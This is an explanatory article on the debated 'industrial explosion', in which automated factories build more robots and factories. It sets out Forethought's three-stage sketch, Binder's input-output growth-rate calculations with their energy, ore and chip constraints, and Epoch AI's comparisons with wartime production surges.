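# What limits industrial-scale robot production: physical constraints, robot skills or regulation

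## The dispute over what would hold back robot production

An industrial explosion is a hypothetical period of accelerating growth in physical production, in which automated factories and robots build more factories and robots. Some forecasters expect this to happen once AI can do most human work. They think the output of mines, power plants and factories, which now takes decades to double, would then double about once a year. The main counterargument is that robots will be unable to do enough of the work for such growth to begin, or that governments and other authorities will not let them. This argument does not depend on shortages of steel or electricity.

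Industry already makes many of its own inputs, such as the parts for machine tools and the steel for steel mills, but it cannot make workers. Binder (2026) points out in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that more factories would be of little use today, because nobody would be free to staff them. People therefore consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and most of the remaining investment replaces worn-out equipment. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost.) A robot that could do a factory worker's job would change this, because factories can make robots. The added robots would dig more ore, build more power plants and factories, and assemble more robots, and each round would start from a larger base than the last.

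Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, describes self-replicating robots as a large array of machines in many factories, each making parts for machines that make parts for other machines. No single machine has to copy itself, as long as the array as a whole can reproduce. A robot arm that only welds car bodies can belong to the array if another machine in it makes welding arms. But reproducing the array depends on every task involved. If only people can wire a new substation, the supply of electricians can limit how fast the whole array grows, however good the robots are at everything else.

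### Origins of the idea

In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), the economist Robin Hanson took a standard growth model, in which output depends on labour and capital, and let the economy build computers that do some of the labour. In the model, computers do few jobs while they are expensive, and they make human workers more valuable. Once they are cheap enough to fill most jobs, the workforce can grow as fast as investors will pay for it. With parameters that Hanson considered conservative, the doubling time of world output fell from 16 years to 18 months, or to 27 months if people kept some jobs for themselves. However, Hanson was writing about machine labour in general, and he assumed that new capital is ready for use as soon as someone pays for it, so the model leaves out the years it takes to build a factory.

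Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, described the idea in physical terms in two long interviews. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2023, he estimated that the car industry handles enough mass each year to make a billion human-sized robots. He imagined AI systems directing people as they converted car plants to make robots. Then he asked how long a set of computers, robots, factories and supporting equipment would take to produce another set of equal size. A year later, in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, he spoke of a "core industrial loop" of energy, mining, computers and manufacturing.

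In May 2025, Davidson and Hadshar adopted the term "industrial explosion", by analogy with the "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve AI. In 2026, Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, published *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of posts that estimates growth rates from government records of what each industry buys from the others.

### Three stages

Forethought divides the process into three stages. The first is AI-directed human labour, in which people do physical work under detailed, real-time instruction from AI. A worker might wear a phone whose camera and microphone let an AI system follow the job and advise on each step. AI systems would also reorganise the work of whole factories and coordinate many people on one building project. This stage needs better AI but no new robots, so it could come early. Forethought guesses that it might raise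 physical output about tenfold, after which the number of people and the speed at which each can work would limit further gains.

Fully autonomous robot factories come next, through a gradual change. People do less and less of the physical work until they do only the tasks at which they have a strong advantage over machines, and eventually none. Many of the early robots might be humanoids, because most equipment today is designed for human bodies, but later robots could take other forms. Once the factories are fully autonomous, the machines can together make all their own parts without human physical labor.

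The last stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build structures at the atomic scale. The argument is that small things, such as bacteria, reproduce faster than large ones, partly because they have more surface per unit of mass through which to absorb materials. In a later Forethought podcast, *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher William MacAskill called the last two stages "autonomous replicators" and "atomically precise manufacturing". The dispute over robot skills and regulation is mostly about the transition from AI-directed human labour to autonomous factories. If that transition fails, nanotechnology would have to be developed some other way.

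Davidson and Hadshar expect all this to start later than the rapid growth of AI's cognitive abilities. AI research tasks are less varied than industrial ones. They also leave a record in documents and code that AI systems can learn from, while data on physical work is expensive to gather. And they happen entirely on computers, so they avoid the frictions of physical work. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, likewise expect AI to take over software research before chip design, and chip design before the mining, building and factory work that chip production needs.

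They also expect industrial growth to be slower, for two reasons. The first is the pace of technical improvement. The computation a dollar buys doubles about every two years and the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles every year or less, while Forethought guesses one to four years for robots. These ranges overlap, so this reason is weak by itself. The second reason, the time lag in physical production, is stronger. A company that has trained a capable AI system can run millions of copies at once, whereas a company that has designed a perfect humanoid needs years to make millions of them. Davidson and colleagues estimate that training a leading AI model takes about three months and building a new chip factory takes years.

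Forethought published *The Industrial Explosion* as a rough research note to gather feedback, and warned that it was less confident than usual in the methods and conclusions. The paper's three stages are a sketch of the order of events, not a forecast with dates.

### Doubling time

Writers on the subject usually express the speed of growth as a doubling time. For a quantity that grows continuously at a rate g, this is 0.69 divided by g, where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. The machine economy in Hanson's model grows continuously at 45% a year, so its doubling time is 0.69 / 0.45, or 1.53 years, which gives the figure of 18 months.

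A constant doubling time, even a short one, means steady exponential growth. Two things can make growth accelerate. Replacing human workers with machines would cut the economy's doubling time from decades to something much shorter. Binder's main calculation covers only this change and holds technology fixed. Forethought also includes the effect of manufacturers learning to make robots more cheaply as they make more of them. If a robot becomes twice as easy to make, the growth rate doubles. The doubling time would then keep shrinking until some limit stopped it.

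### Robots unable, or robots not permitted

These growth estimates assume that machines can do the work and that their owners are allowed to use them for it. There are two counterarguments, each rejecting one of these assumptions.

Shulman calls an extreme version of the inability argument "denying that robots can exist". In this version, AI can do every mental task, but engineers cannot build bodies with enough strength and dexterity for manual jobs. Output would still grow a great deal, since AI could direct people's manual work, but this growth would stop once every available person was already working under AI direction. Shulman replies, in the 80,000 Hours interview, that robots have improved for decades and that animals show what a physical body can do. That is a good reply to the claim that capable robots will never exist, but a much weaker one to the milder claim that robots will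 do most industrial tasks fairly soon and fail for a long time at a few that every factory needs. Cost also matters, because a robot that can lay cable only at ten times an electrician's wage has not, for practical purposes, taken over the task.

Binder concedes part of the point. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, economists who forecast slow growth are implicitly forecasting that full automation will not happen, which "may be right, but it is a claim about technology rather than economics". If so, a growth calculation that assumes full automation cannot refute them, because it only shows what would follow if they were wrong about automation.

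According to the permission argument, a lack of permission could hold back production even if robots are excellent. A law might require a person at the controls of a crane, a safety standard might keep a robot away from human workers, a union contract might reserve a job, or a planning authority might refuse the site for a factory. Binder accepts that regulation will slow deployment but thinks it cannot stop it, because an automated economy could grow almost anywhere and the profits would tempt some government to allow it. Shulman likewise expects "regulatory havens", and gives the United Arab Emirates as a possible example. Davidson and colleagues think China and the Gulf states could play a large part in growth that depends on physical production, given their industrial base and more permissive rules. However, they set aside regulation and conflict when estimating the probabilities that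 growth would accelerate.

Robot production could be held back because robots can't do some tasks or because rules forbid them to, and these two obstacles would have different effects. If robots lack the ability, they fail in trials, or succeed too slowly or at too high a price. Repealing a law changes little, and permissive countries grow no faster than strict ones with the same machines. Wages rise for people who can do the tasks robots can't, and output rises when someone builds a better robot. If robots lack permission, they do well in trials but are still absent from the workplaces that exclude them. Output differs between neighbouring jurisdictions, investment moves toward the more lenient one, and changing the rules makes output jump in a way that a better robot would not.

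In practice, regulatory limits and skill limits will often be hard to separate. A safety authority may ban a robot because it drops things or fails to notice people, in which case the ban is partly a result of poor skill and might be lifted for a more reliable machine. In principle, regulation can also hold back skill, because a rule that keeps robots off building sites prevents their makers from gathering the data that would improve them.

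### Which tasks are enough

"Enough tasks" here is narrower than "most jobs". The loop needs mining, energy supply, construction, machinery and robot making, plus the chips that control the robots and the transport that connects these industries. Binder names construction, machining and assembly as the tasks to automate, and says that whether AI can replace doctors, lawyers or babysitters is irrelevant to how fast the machine economy can grow.

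Shulman discusses robot nannies at some length in the 80,000 Hours interview and thinks parents would come to prefer them. He uses the example to argue against the idea that human tastes will protect many jobs, and he treats a human-like appearance as irrelevant to the core industrial loop. An economy could leave all its childcare and surgery to people and still double its output of steel and machines every year. Its measured GDP might grow more slowly, because human services would become expensive relative to manufactured goods, so Binder counts physical output instead.

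This narrows the relevant evidence on both sides. A robot's failure to comfort a child is irrelevant to the counterargument, and a robot's success at folding laundry matters only slightly, to the extent that factory work uses the same skills. Tests of whether robots can repair a jammed conveyor or fit pipe in a half-built plant would be much more informative.

### Three kinds of limit

Several limits can apply to robot production at once. A physical constraint is a limit set by factories, components, materials, energy or construction time. Task coverage is the share of the work in a production process that robots can do reliably and at an acceptable cost. Permission is whether laws, safety standards, contracts and public authorities allow robots to do a task or a site to exist. The binding constraint is the limit that currently determines output, so relaxing it alone would raise output.

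In a hypothetical town, suppliers can deliver parts for 100 robots, local firms have useful work for 20, and the authorities permit 10. The town will run 10 robots because permission is the binding constraint, and doubling the supply of parts would not change that number. Better robots alone would not change it either. If the authorities lifted every restriction, the town would run 20 robots, because the range of tasks robots can do would then be the limit. To reach 100, the town would need both wider permission and more capable robots, and the supply of parts would then become the limit.

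So removing one obstacle may not lead to rapid growth, because another may soon limit production. The cause of a shortage can also be easy to mistake, because the limits affect one another over time. Shulman remarked on the Dwarkesh Podcast that robot hands are expensive partly because manufacturers make them in very small runs, and that the runs are small partly because the software to control the hands does not exist. A buyer who wanted a million hands tomorrow would face a physical constraint, but one caused partly by years in which robots could do few tasks.

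### Whether, when and how fast

The dispute mixes three questions: whether rapid growth in robot production starts at all, when it starts, and how fast it then proceeds. A task that industry cannot avoid and robots can never do would affect whether growth starts. A law that ends after ten years affects when it starts. The time it takes to build a factory mostly affects how fast it proceeds.

Binder's growth calculations address the last of these. An Effective Altruism Forum user who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. On timing, Binder argues that slow adoption would at worst delay the explosion, and that a few years' delay is small compared with the uncertainty over whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050. That may be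 fair for a forecaster choosing a date, but a few years matter more to a government, since by Binder's own arithmetic a country with a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year has four times the production of its rival. If robots became able and allowed to do all industrial work in 2045, and output then doubled every year, the growth models would have been right about the speed, but anyone who had used them to predict an explosion by 2030 would have been wrong by 15 years.

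## How fast growth models say automated industry could double

Forethought and Binder both estimate that fully automated industry could double in about a year, and they reach this figure by different routes.

### Two quick estimates

Forethought's first method compares the value American manufacturers add in a year with the value of their capital, meaning their buildings and equipment. Value added is a sector's sales minus the cost of the materials and services it buys from other sectors. Forethought gives value added as 2.6 and capital as 5.4, both in billions of dollars, but the unit should be trillions. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, which uses the asset accounts of the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, puts the equipment and structures of all private industry at about $27 trillion, which is 5,000 times $5.4 billion. The error does not affect the result, which depends only on the ratio.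 Manufacturers add value equal to their whole capital in 5.4 / 2.6, or about 2.1 years. If they turned all the value they added into new capital that went to work at once, they would grow at 48% a year and double in 1.4 years.

The second method is based on a single robot. If it costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year, it earns back its price in five months.

The first raw figure is too slow because many factories stand idle for part of the week, and robots could run them day and night. The second is too fast because robots need machine tools, a building, electricity and materials to produce anything, and the supply of all these has to double too. With these corrections, both estimates come to about a year.

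The agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because the size of each correction is a matter of judgement. Neither method accounts for the supply chain. A carmaker cannot keep doubling its output unless steel mills and power companies also expand, and power companies need unusually large amounts of capital per dollar of sales.

### From an input-output table to a growth rate

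Binder's method does follow the supply chain. It uses input-output tables, in which each industry has a column listing what it buys from every other industry to make a dollar's worth of output. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the technique in the 1930s. According to Binder, Leontief used it in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. Companion accounts list each industry's buildings and equipment and how quickly they wear out. Binder uses these records to calculate the Von Neumann growth rate, the fastest rate at which an economy can grow with given production methods if it reinvests all its surplus.

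A simple example is an invented economy in which one industry makes steel and the other makes machines, including the robots that do all the work.

| To make one unit a year | Steel (one tonne) | Machines (one machine) |
|---|---|---|
| Steel used up | none | 10 tonnes |
| Machines in place | 1/20 of a machine | 1 machine |

Each machine in a steel mill makes 20 tonnes of steel a year, and each machine in a machine shop turns 10 tonnes of steel into one new machine a year. One in six machines wears out each year.

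Suppose the economy has 90 machines. If 30 of them make steel, they produce 600 tonnes a year, exactly enough for the other 60 to build 60 new machines. Fifteen of these replace worn-out machines, so the stock grows by 45, or 50% a year. At that rate it doubles in 0.69 / 0.5, or about 1.4 years. This 50% is the Von Neumann rate, the fastest growth that any division of the machines allows. If 60 machines made steel and 30 built machines, some steel would go unused and only 30 new machines would be built. After 15 replacements, the stock would grow by 15, or 17%.

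A real table must balance in the same way for hundreds of goods at once. If x is the list of outputs, the condition is

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

where Ax stands for goods that industries use up, Dx for the replacement of worn-out capital, and gBx for the new capital that lets every industry grow at the rate g. In the example, all 600 tonnes of steel go into machines, and the 60 new machines equal 15 replacements plus 0.5 × 90 additions. A standard theorem about such systems, the Perron–Frobenius theorem, guarantees a single highest growth rate, together with the mix of outputs that sustains it.

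### Binder's growth rates

Binder fills in the equation with US accounts for 398 industries in 2017, the latest year with detailed tables. He adds roads, water systems and public power plants to the capital that industry needs, which raises the total from $27 trillion to about $34 trillion. Then he replaces every worker with capital. Each industry must hold robots in proportion to the wages it pays for physical work and buy computing services in proportion to its total wages.

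In the central case a robot body costs $30,000, which is a forecast for mass production. If it works around the clock at $30 an hour, it does about $260,000 worth of work a year and pays for itself in six weeks. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, humanoids built in small numbers cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a mass-production cost below $100,000 is plausible by comparison with cars. For the robots' control, Binder uses Carlsmith's 2020 estimate of the computation that would match a human brain. On that estimate, a server with eight AI chips replaces about 130 workers and costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre.

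The results depend on how intensively plants run. Each cell below gives the yearly growth rate, followed by the doubling time.

| Use of plants | Free labour | Central costs | Robots and computing cost ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 0.61 (1.1 years) | 0.56 (1.2 years) | 0.33 (2.1 years) |
| Full production on existing shifts | 0.77 (0.9 years) | 0.72 (1.0 years) | 0.42 (1.7 years) |
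| Emergency | 0.85 (0.8 years) | 0.79 (0.9 years) | 0.46 (1.5 years) |
| Every hour of the week | 1.38 (0.5 years) | 1.26 (0.6 years) | 0.69 (1.0 years) |

"Emergency" is the most that plants could produce with no limit on working hours, as in a wartime mobilisation, while still stopping for maintenance. Binder expects an automated economy to operate between this level and the one in the last row.

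Robots and computing make little difference in the central case because they are a small part of what the economy has to build. On the fastest growth path, robot manufacturing is 1.4% of output and data centres are 0.5%. Most of the effort goes into ordinary factories and their equipment, so construction rises from 4.7% of output to 19.5%, and machinery from 1.1% to 17.1%.

In the table above, a tenfold increase in the price of robots and chips cuts the growth rate from 0.56 to 0.33 at current utilisation, which lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 years to 2.1. Growth would still be extraordinarily fast, but the effect is larger than Binder suggests in his later summary of the work, where he writes that even a tenfold increase would not affect the growth rate significantly. The uncertainty is also wider than tenfold, because plausible estimates of the computation needed to match a brain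 span four orders of magnitude. In reply to readers, Binder accepted that growth could be much slower if AI needed 1,000 times as much computing, though he expects the cost to fall quickly.

The choice of American data matters less. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 rich countries, using a coarser table of 45 industries. He set aside Ireland, where multinationals' accounting inflates output, and the United Kingdom, where the capital data look faulty. The other rates ranged from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France and averaged 0.54, the same as the American figure in that table. He could not find reliable data for China, but expects a somewhat higher rate there because Chinese industry uses more labour and less capital.

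It is harder to know how well tables for 2017 describe an economy that has never existed. Leontief projected steel demand for an economy with a broadly familiar mix of industries, whereas Binder's calculation gives machinery 16 times its present share of output. It also assumes that each additional dollar of machinery requires the same inputs as the average dollar did in 2017. The calculation uses dollars in place of physical quantities, and an industry's average can hide a shortage of one component.

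### Building time, ore and oil

The rates in the table are based on the assumption that a factory starts producing as soon as its materials exist. This simplification matters little in a slow-growing economy, but at a growth rate of 0.8 a year, output more than doubles while capital sits unused on a building site for two years.

Materials wait an average of about half the construction time before a factory is finished, because they arrive throughout the job. Most factories take one to two years to build, so the average wait is six months to a year. Tesla built its Shanghai car plant in 168 days, an average wait of about three months. With emergency utilisation and central costs, a three-month wait for buildings lowers the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.73 per year, a six-month wait to 0.68, and a one-year wait to 0.60. Even a two-year wait for buildings combined with a six-month wait for equipment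 leaves it at 0.46, a doubling time of 1.5 years. Delay slows growth because more of the capital is unfinished at any moment, but builders can work on many factories at once.

Poorer ore also has a small effect, at least at first. Iron is so abundant that *The AI Industrial Explosion* treats it as practically unlimited. Copper is scarcer, and the ore miners dig has fallen from about 2% copper in 1900 to about 0.5% today. Each time the grade halves, they must dig twice as much rock for the same amount of metal. By Binder's estimate, a tonne of copper would take 1.4 times as much mining capital once the economy had doubled and 3.3 times as much once it had grown tenfold. Scarcer metals together take only about 0.02 off the yearly growth rate, partly because mining is a small share of what the economy must build. Manufacturers can also use aluminium instead of copper for most wiring.

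However, an economy that doubles every year grows tenfold in 3.3 years, so these estimates cover only the beginning of the process. At that size, copper miners would be working ore close to a grade of about 0.1%. Below that grade, most of the copper sits inside the crystals of ordinary rock, and extracting it takes 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Binder says his smooth projection probably breaks down there.

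Oil would run short sooner. The world has extracted about 1,570 billion barrels, and producers could recover about 1,500 billion more. Binder estimates that building a second stock of capital as large as today's would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, including the fuel that vehicles and plants burn along the way. An economy five times the present size would need 2,500 to 3,500 billion. When a reader objected that industry can already make liquid fuel from coal or gas, Binder agreed that substitutes exist and said his limit applied to today's methods. Coal could last through many doublings, but burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate.

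So a large automated economy would probably have to run on electricity from other sources, which slows growth. Solar panels and batteries need more capital per unit of power than the present grid, and electricity would have to replace the fuel that vehicles and furnaces burn. With costs that US government researchers project for 2030, solar power with four hours of battery storage gives a growth rate of 0.45 and nuclear power gives 0.50, compared with 0.79 for the present energy system. With 2023 costs, the solar rate is 0.37. Both solar rates are too high, because four hours of storage will not power a factory through the night, as Binder agreed when a reader pointed it out.

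Binder's more favourable combined estimate doubles the cost of mining and fossil fuels to cover both poorer ore and the change to a more capital-intensive grid. With average waits of one month for equipment and six months for structures, growth at emergency utilisation is 0.59 a year, a doubling time of 1.2 years. But before delays, the doubled costs reduce growth only to 0.70 a year, whereas full electrification in his own runs reduces it to 0.45 or 0.50. Two years is therefore a better estimate than one for an economy without fossil fuels, and Binder reaches much the same conclusion in his later summary.

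### Chips as a possible exception

A reader of Binder's first post expected the supply of advanced chips to be the main limit on doubling physical capital. Binder, who posts as djbinder, replied that chip plants are too small a share of the capital in a growing economy to limit its growth, and that firms could make up for long lead times by investing in more capacity. He added that he had not studied chips in detail and might have missed a bottleneck hidden inside a larger industry. The reader was unconvinced, saying that the whole question was whether much higher spending can speed up such a complex industry, and that the limit might appear at the fourth doubling rather than the first.

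Evidence from the chip industry's suppliers gives some support to this doubt. Chipmakers print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* puts ASML's capacity at about 65 of them a year, with lead times of 12 to 18 months, and argues that specialised component suppliers would hold ASML back even if AI did all the engineering. Binder leaves order backlogs out of his delays because a backlog measures the length of a queue, not the time it takes to build something. That is reasonable if suppliers can expand as readily as the average firm in their industry, but a backlog at the few suppliers whose parts nobody else can make may be a sign that they can't.

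Some of the evidence for a chip bottleneck is about labor shortages, though. *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production* (Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt, 2025) found that a shortage of skilled workers would probably keep the total computing capacity manufacturers can supply by 2034 below a cumulative 10^36 operations, although it still considered a large expansion plausible. Full automation would by definition remove that shortage. The limits on ASML come from a scenario in which AI does all the office work but no humanoid robots are available, so capable robots would also relax some of those limits.

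If the most advanced chips stayed scarce, robot owners could use more of the older kinds, which are easier to make in quantity. Computing would then cost more. The tenfold column roughly indicates the effect, with growth of 0.46 a year at emergency utilisation, or a doubling time of 1.5 years. This estimate does not cover a complete lack of suitable chips, which the model cannot rule out because it sorts the whole economy into only 398 industries.

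### Starting from today's economy

The Von Neumann rate applies only once industry has the right composition. Today's economy resembles the two-sector example with too many machines in the steel mills, except that its excess capacity is in houses, shops and offices. Binder therefore built a second model, which covers the change from today's composition to the right one.

The model divides the US economy into 71 industries. At each moment, an imaginary planner decides how much of each industry's capacity to use and where to put new capital, while households still receive everything they consume now. Whatever the eventual aim, the planner does best by first expanding the industries that make capital goods. Output of machinery and metals doubles within months because these industries start small and the planner can direct much investment to them.

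Energy is the last to double because utilities are already a large part of the economy and each additional power plant needs an unusual amount of capital. Everything else needs energy, so Binder treats energy output doubling as the best single sign that the whole economy has doubled. With emergency utilisation and no delays, energy output doubles after 2.4 years, reaches four times its starting level after 3.8 years and eight times after 4.9. If plants run only as much as they do now, the first doubling takes 4.3 years.

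Realistic delays and investment rates lengthen the doubling time. If new capital takes half a year to start producing and half of output is invested, energy doubles after 4.3 years and again 2.3 years later. Across the combinations Binder finds most plausible, the first doubling takes four to five years. With a one-year lag and only 30% of output invested, it takes 6.7 years. Demolishing unneeded buildings for their materials would save a few months at most, because people are using most existing capital and houses contain little that a factory needs.

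The number of robots passes 20 million about four years after full automation arrives and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth year. Binder finds the early rise broadly comparable with Epoch AI's estimates of how many humanoids suppliers could make, but notes that builders might need extra time at first to learn automated construction.

No real economy has a planner who foresees every shortage. Investors would compete for the same machine tools and construction crews, and Binder expects the prices of physical goods to rise at first, with more people working in factories while the boom lasts. A simpler calculation suggests that poor coordination would delay growth without preventing it. Suppose investors put a fraction i of national output each year into a separate, fully automated sector, which reinvests everything it makes and grows at the rate g. If a dollar of yearly output takes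 k dollars of capital, the new sector matches the old economy after

t = (1/g) × ln(1 + gk/i)

years. Because i appears inside a logarithm, it has little influence. Binder finds that investing 13% of output, about what the United States now puts into physical capital, doubles the economy in about five years. With 0.1% it takes about twelve.

But the formula assumes that even a tiny automated sector has its own proportionate share of every mine, chip plant and steel mill. In practice a chip plant has a minimum efficient size, so a small automated sector would have to buy many of its inputs from the existing economy. It could not grow at its full rate until it could make those inputs itself.

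Consumption slows growth more predictably. In the two-sector economy, if households took a quarter of all new machines, 15 of the 60 would leave industry each year and another 15 would replace worn-out ones. The remaining 30 would add 33% to the stock, and the doubling time would rise from 1.4 years to 2.1. Binder estimates the effect with a Ramsey model, in which people weigh consumption now against more consumption later. He finds that consumption lowers growth at emergency utilisation from 0.59 to 0.32 a year, a doubling time of 2.2 years. His later article gives a doubling time of 20 months for an economy that reinvests half its output. That implies growth of about 0.42 a year, and so less drag from delays and fuel costs than in his earlier estimate.

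A lack of buyers probably wouldn't limit the first few doublings, although one reader asked who would buy all the goods. According to Binder, bringing everyone in the world to the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. After that, continued growth would depend on what the owners of the machines wanted, which an input-output table doesn't measure.

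### Faster methods and the energy floor

Today's factories are designed for human workers, who are expensive and need comfortable conditions. In the third part of the series, Binder asks how much faster growth would be if firms redesigned production for cheap robot labour, using only methods that exist or once existed.

Removing offices, driver's cabs and other things that only human workers need is the most certain of these changes. Combining it with cutting each industry's delays to the shortest that builders have achieved gives a growth rate of 0.88. Better management, cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, and using more labour in place of capital raise the rate to between 1.28 and 1.41. Some of those inputs are weak. The 1.41 figure uses the AI model Claude's estimates of how much lighter and less durable each kind of equipment could become, and Binder says these estimates are not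 based on measurements.

Binder then turns to old input-output tables. The growth rate that American methods would allow with free labour has more than halved since 1947, because industry has replaced workers with machines. A steel mill with many workers and little equipment was expensive to run at high wages, but it would suit an economy with cheap robots. For each of 97 goods he considers comparable, Binder's model uses the best method from any of five years between 1947 and 2017. With most of the other changes included, growth reaches 1.69 to 1.84 a year. His central range for existing and past methods is 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling time of about four to eight months.

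These faster rates depend on more capable robots, so they are a weaker reply to doubts about robot skills. An older mill has more manual jobs, in less orderly conditions, than a modern one. If robots do some of those jobs poorly, firms will have to keep using capital-heavy methods, and growth will be slower.

Delays also matter more as growth speeds up. Suppose capital produces new capital at a rate r, but each addition takes a time τ to start work. The growth rate g then settles where g = r × e^(−gτ). With a half-year delay, r = 1 gives growth of 0.70 a year, and doubling r to 2 raises it only to 1.13. When growth is fast, shortening the delay increases it more than making machines more productive does.

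Forethought estimates that manufacturers will have learned enough to double the robots' growth rate once the number of robots has doubled one to five times. The range is wide because industries have improved at very different speeds. One reader suggested that superintelligent designers might need fewer doublings than human engineers have. Another argued that Forethought's shortest doubling times were too short for factories that run on solar power, because making the panels takes energy.

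Binder examines this energy floor in the fourth part. If a panel takes 100 megajoules to make and yields 10 megajoules a day, it replaces that energy in ten days, and an economy running on such panels cannot grow by more than 10% a day. In the input-output model, today's solar plants take 1.6 years to generate the energy used to make them, which keeps the growth rate below 0.64 a year. Much of the material in a panel makes it last for decades, but a solar-powered economy that doubled every few months would do better with thin panels that lasted a year. Binder calculates that a system of such panels, with storage and 1,000 kilometres of transmission lines, could generate the energy used to make it in about ten days. Once he includes the factories that make the system and the delays between steps, the shortest doubling time for energy supply is about ten days to a month.

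This bound covers only one industry and is far from a forecast. The design relies on perovskite tandem cells, layered solar cells that manufacturers have not yet produced on a large scale. It would also exhaust current reserves of iodine and caesium after a few doublings of world power supply, unless producers found new sources or changed the design. In Binder's model of present technology, even if energy were free, the maximum growth rate would rise only from 1.15 to about 1.5, because machine tools and steel would then limit growth. He thinks production of robots and chips could be harder to speed up than energy production, since their supply chains are much longer.

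### What the models take for granted

None of these calculations tests whether robots can do the work. Binder converts each industry's wages into robots and computing at a single rate, so a dollar paid to a welder on a car line counts the same as one paid to someone repairing a blast furnace. This conversion assumes that robots can do every task. If they could do the welding but not the furnace repair, the equation would need another row for furnace repairers, who can't be manufactured, and growth would depend on how many there were and how much production each could support. Binder replies that workers freed from other jobs could do the remaining tasks for several doublings.

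Binder's case for full coverage rests on a separate argument about control. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and have since used remotely controlled machines to perform surgery and build underwater structures. Binder concludes that machine bodies are already good enough for skilled work and that AI able to do every remote job could control them. The examples show that a machine under competent control can do difficult physical tasks. They are weaker evidence about the cost of using machines for ordinary jobs because, as he says, remote control was worthwhile only where a person could not be present.

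The models also assume that the law permits this growth. Emergency utilisation means factories running day and night, and the shortened delays in the third part exclude all time spent on permits and other official procedures. Moorhouse's introduction to the interview with Binder says that annual doubling holds even under heavy regulation. That is true of rules that only add to costs, because the 2017 tables already include what American firms spent on complying with the law. But the tables don't account for prohibitions, such as a ban on unattended machines in mines or a refusal to allow new copper smelters. The growth rate would have to be recalculated with the affected industry limited to what the law allowed.

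## What supply chains and past production surges show

The growth rates that Binder and Forethought calculate apply once machines do all industrial work. Before that, people have to run the factories and build the first millions of robots. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates how quickly they could do this. The study comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends.

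Denain and Rivière suppose that robots suddenly become able to do most manual tasks in the next few years, so that demand is almost unlimited and capital is no longer scarce. In this scenario, ordinary engineers, managers and workers still run production. The study mostly leaves out robots that help build other robots, and it does not model a superintelligent AI directing the expansion. Because Denain and Rivière assume the robots have the necessary skills, they study only how much factories and parts would limit production. They estimate this from the growth of other industries in past emergencies and from the time, workers and components that robot factories need.

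### Robot production in 2025

| Type of robot | Production in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | about 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | about 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | about 16 million | 2.7 years |

Humanoid production is growing fastest, but Denain and Rivière distrust the trend because going from a few hundred machines to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million, and most buyers so far want humanoids for research or marketing. The quadruped trend is firmer because companies buy these robots for inspection and security, and Chinese makers led by Unitree have cut prices by more than 90% relative to the American firm Boston Dynamics. Growth in robotic arms, an old product, picked up again in the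 2010s after a long plateau, when Chinese manufacturing expanded.

### Growth in past emergencies

Denain and Rivière looked for cases where a sudden shock forced manufacturers to raise output quickly, and compared the yearly growth multiplier before and after each shock. A multiplier of 2.8 means each year's output was 2.8 times the previous year's. The last column below shows the later multiplier divided by the earlier one.

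| Case | Before | After | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| World production of FPV drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

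(FPV, or first-person view, drones are small aircraft that a pilot steers by live video.)

Denain and Rivière conclude that in the most comparable cases a shock multiplies yearly growth by 1.4 to 2.2. Fighters, tanks and shells fall within this range. Synthetic rubber is far above it and drones are below it, although Ukrainian drones are one of the examples in the study's summary. Output rose in all six cases, so they provide little evidence of how often an industry fails to respond.

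Of past production surges, American wartime fighter production probably most resembles robot production. Fighters were complicated machines with many precise parts, and car companies converted their plants to make military equipment. But the government could redirect whole industries, whereas a robot maker would have to outbid other firms for workers and motors. However, demand for a machine that could replace much of the world's manual labour might be far larger than any wartime order.

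Tank production was similar. American output was already growing 2.57-fold a year before the shock, much as humanoid output is now growing quickly from a low base. Soviet growth reached only 1.91-fold a year, so even a war for national survival did not always double output every year.

Synthetic rubber was made in chemical plants, which have little in common with assembly lines. The industry started from almost nothing, which made it easier to multiply output many times over, but the United States still took four years to build it, even with massive government funding. Synthetic rubber may be a reasonable guide to scaling up production of components that hardly anyone makes yet, such as very small gears for robot fingers.

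FPV drones contain motors, batteries and electronics, as robots do. Drone makers began in small workshops without conventional factories and reached more than two million drones a year. That is hard to reconcile with the worldwide multiplier of 1.32, so production probably grew much faster in Ukraine than in the world as a whole. This is good evidence that people can assemble machines quickly from parts already on sale, but humanoids also need precision gears, which are much scarcer.

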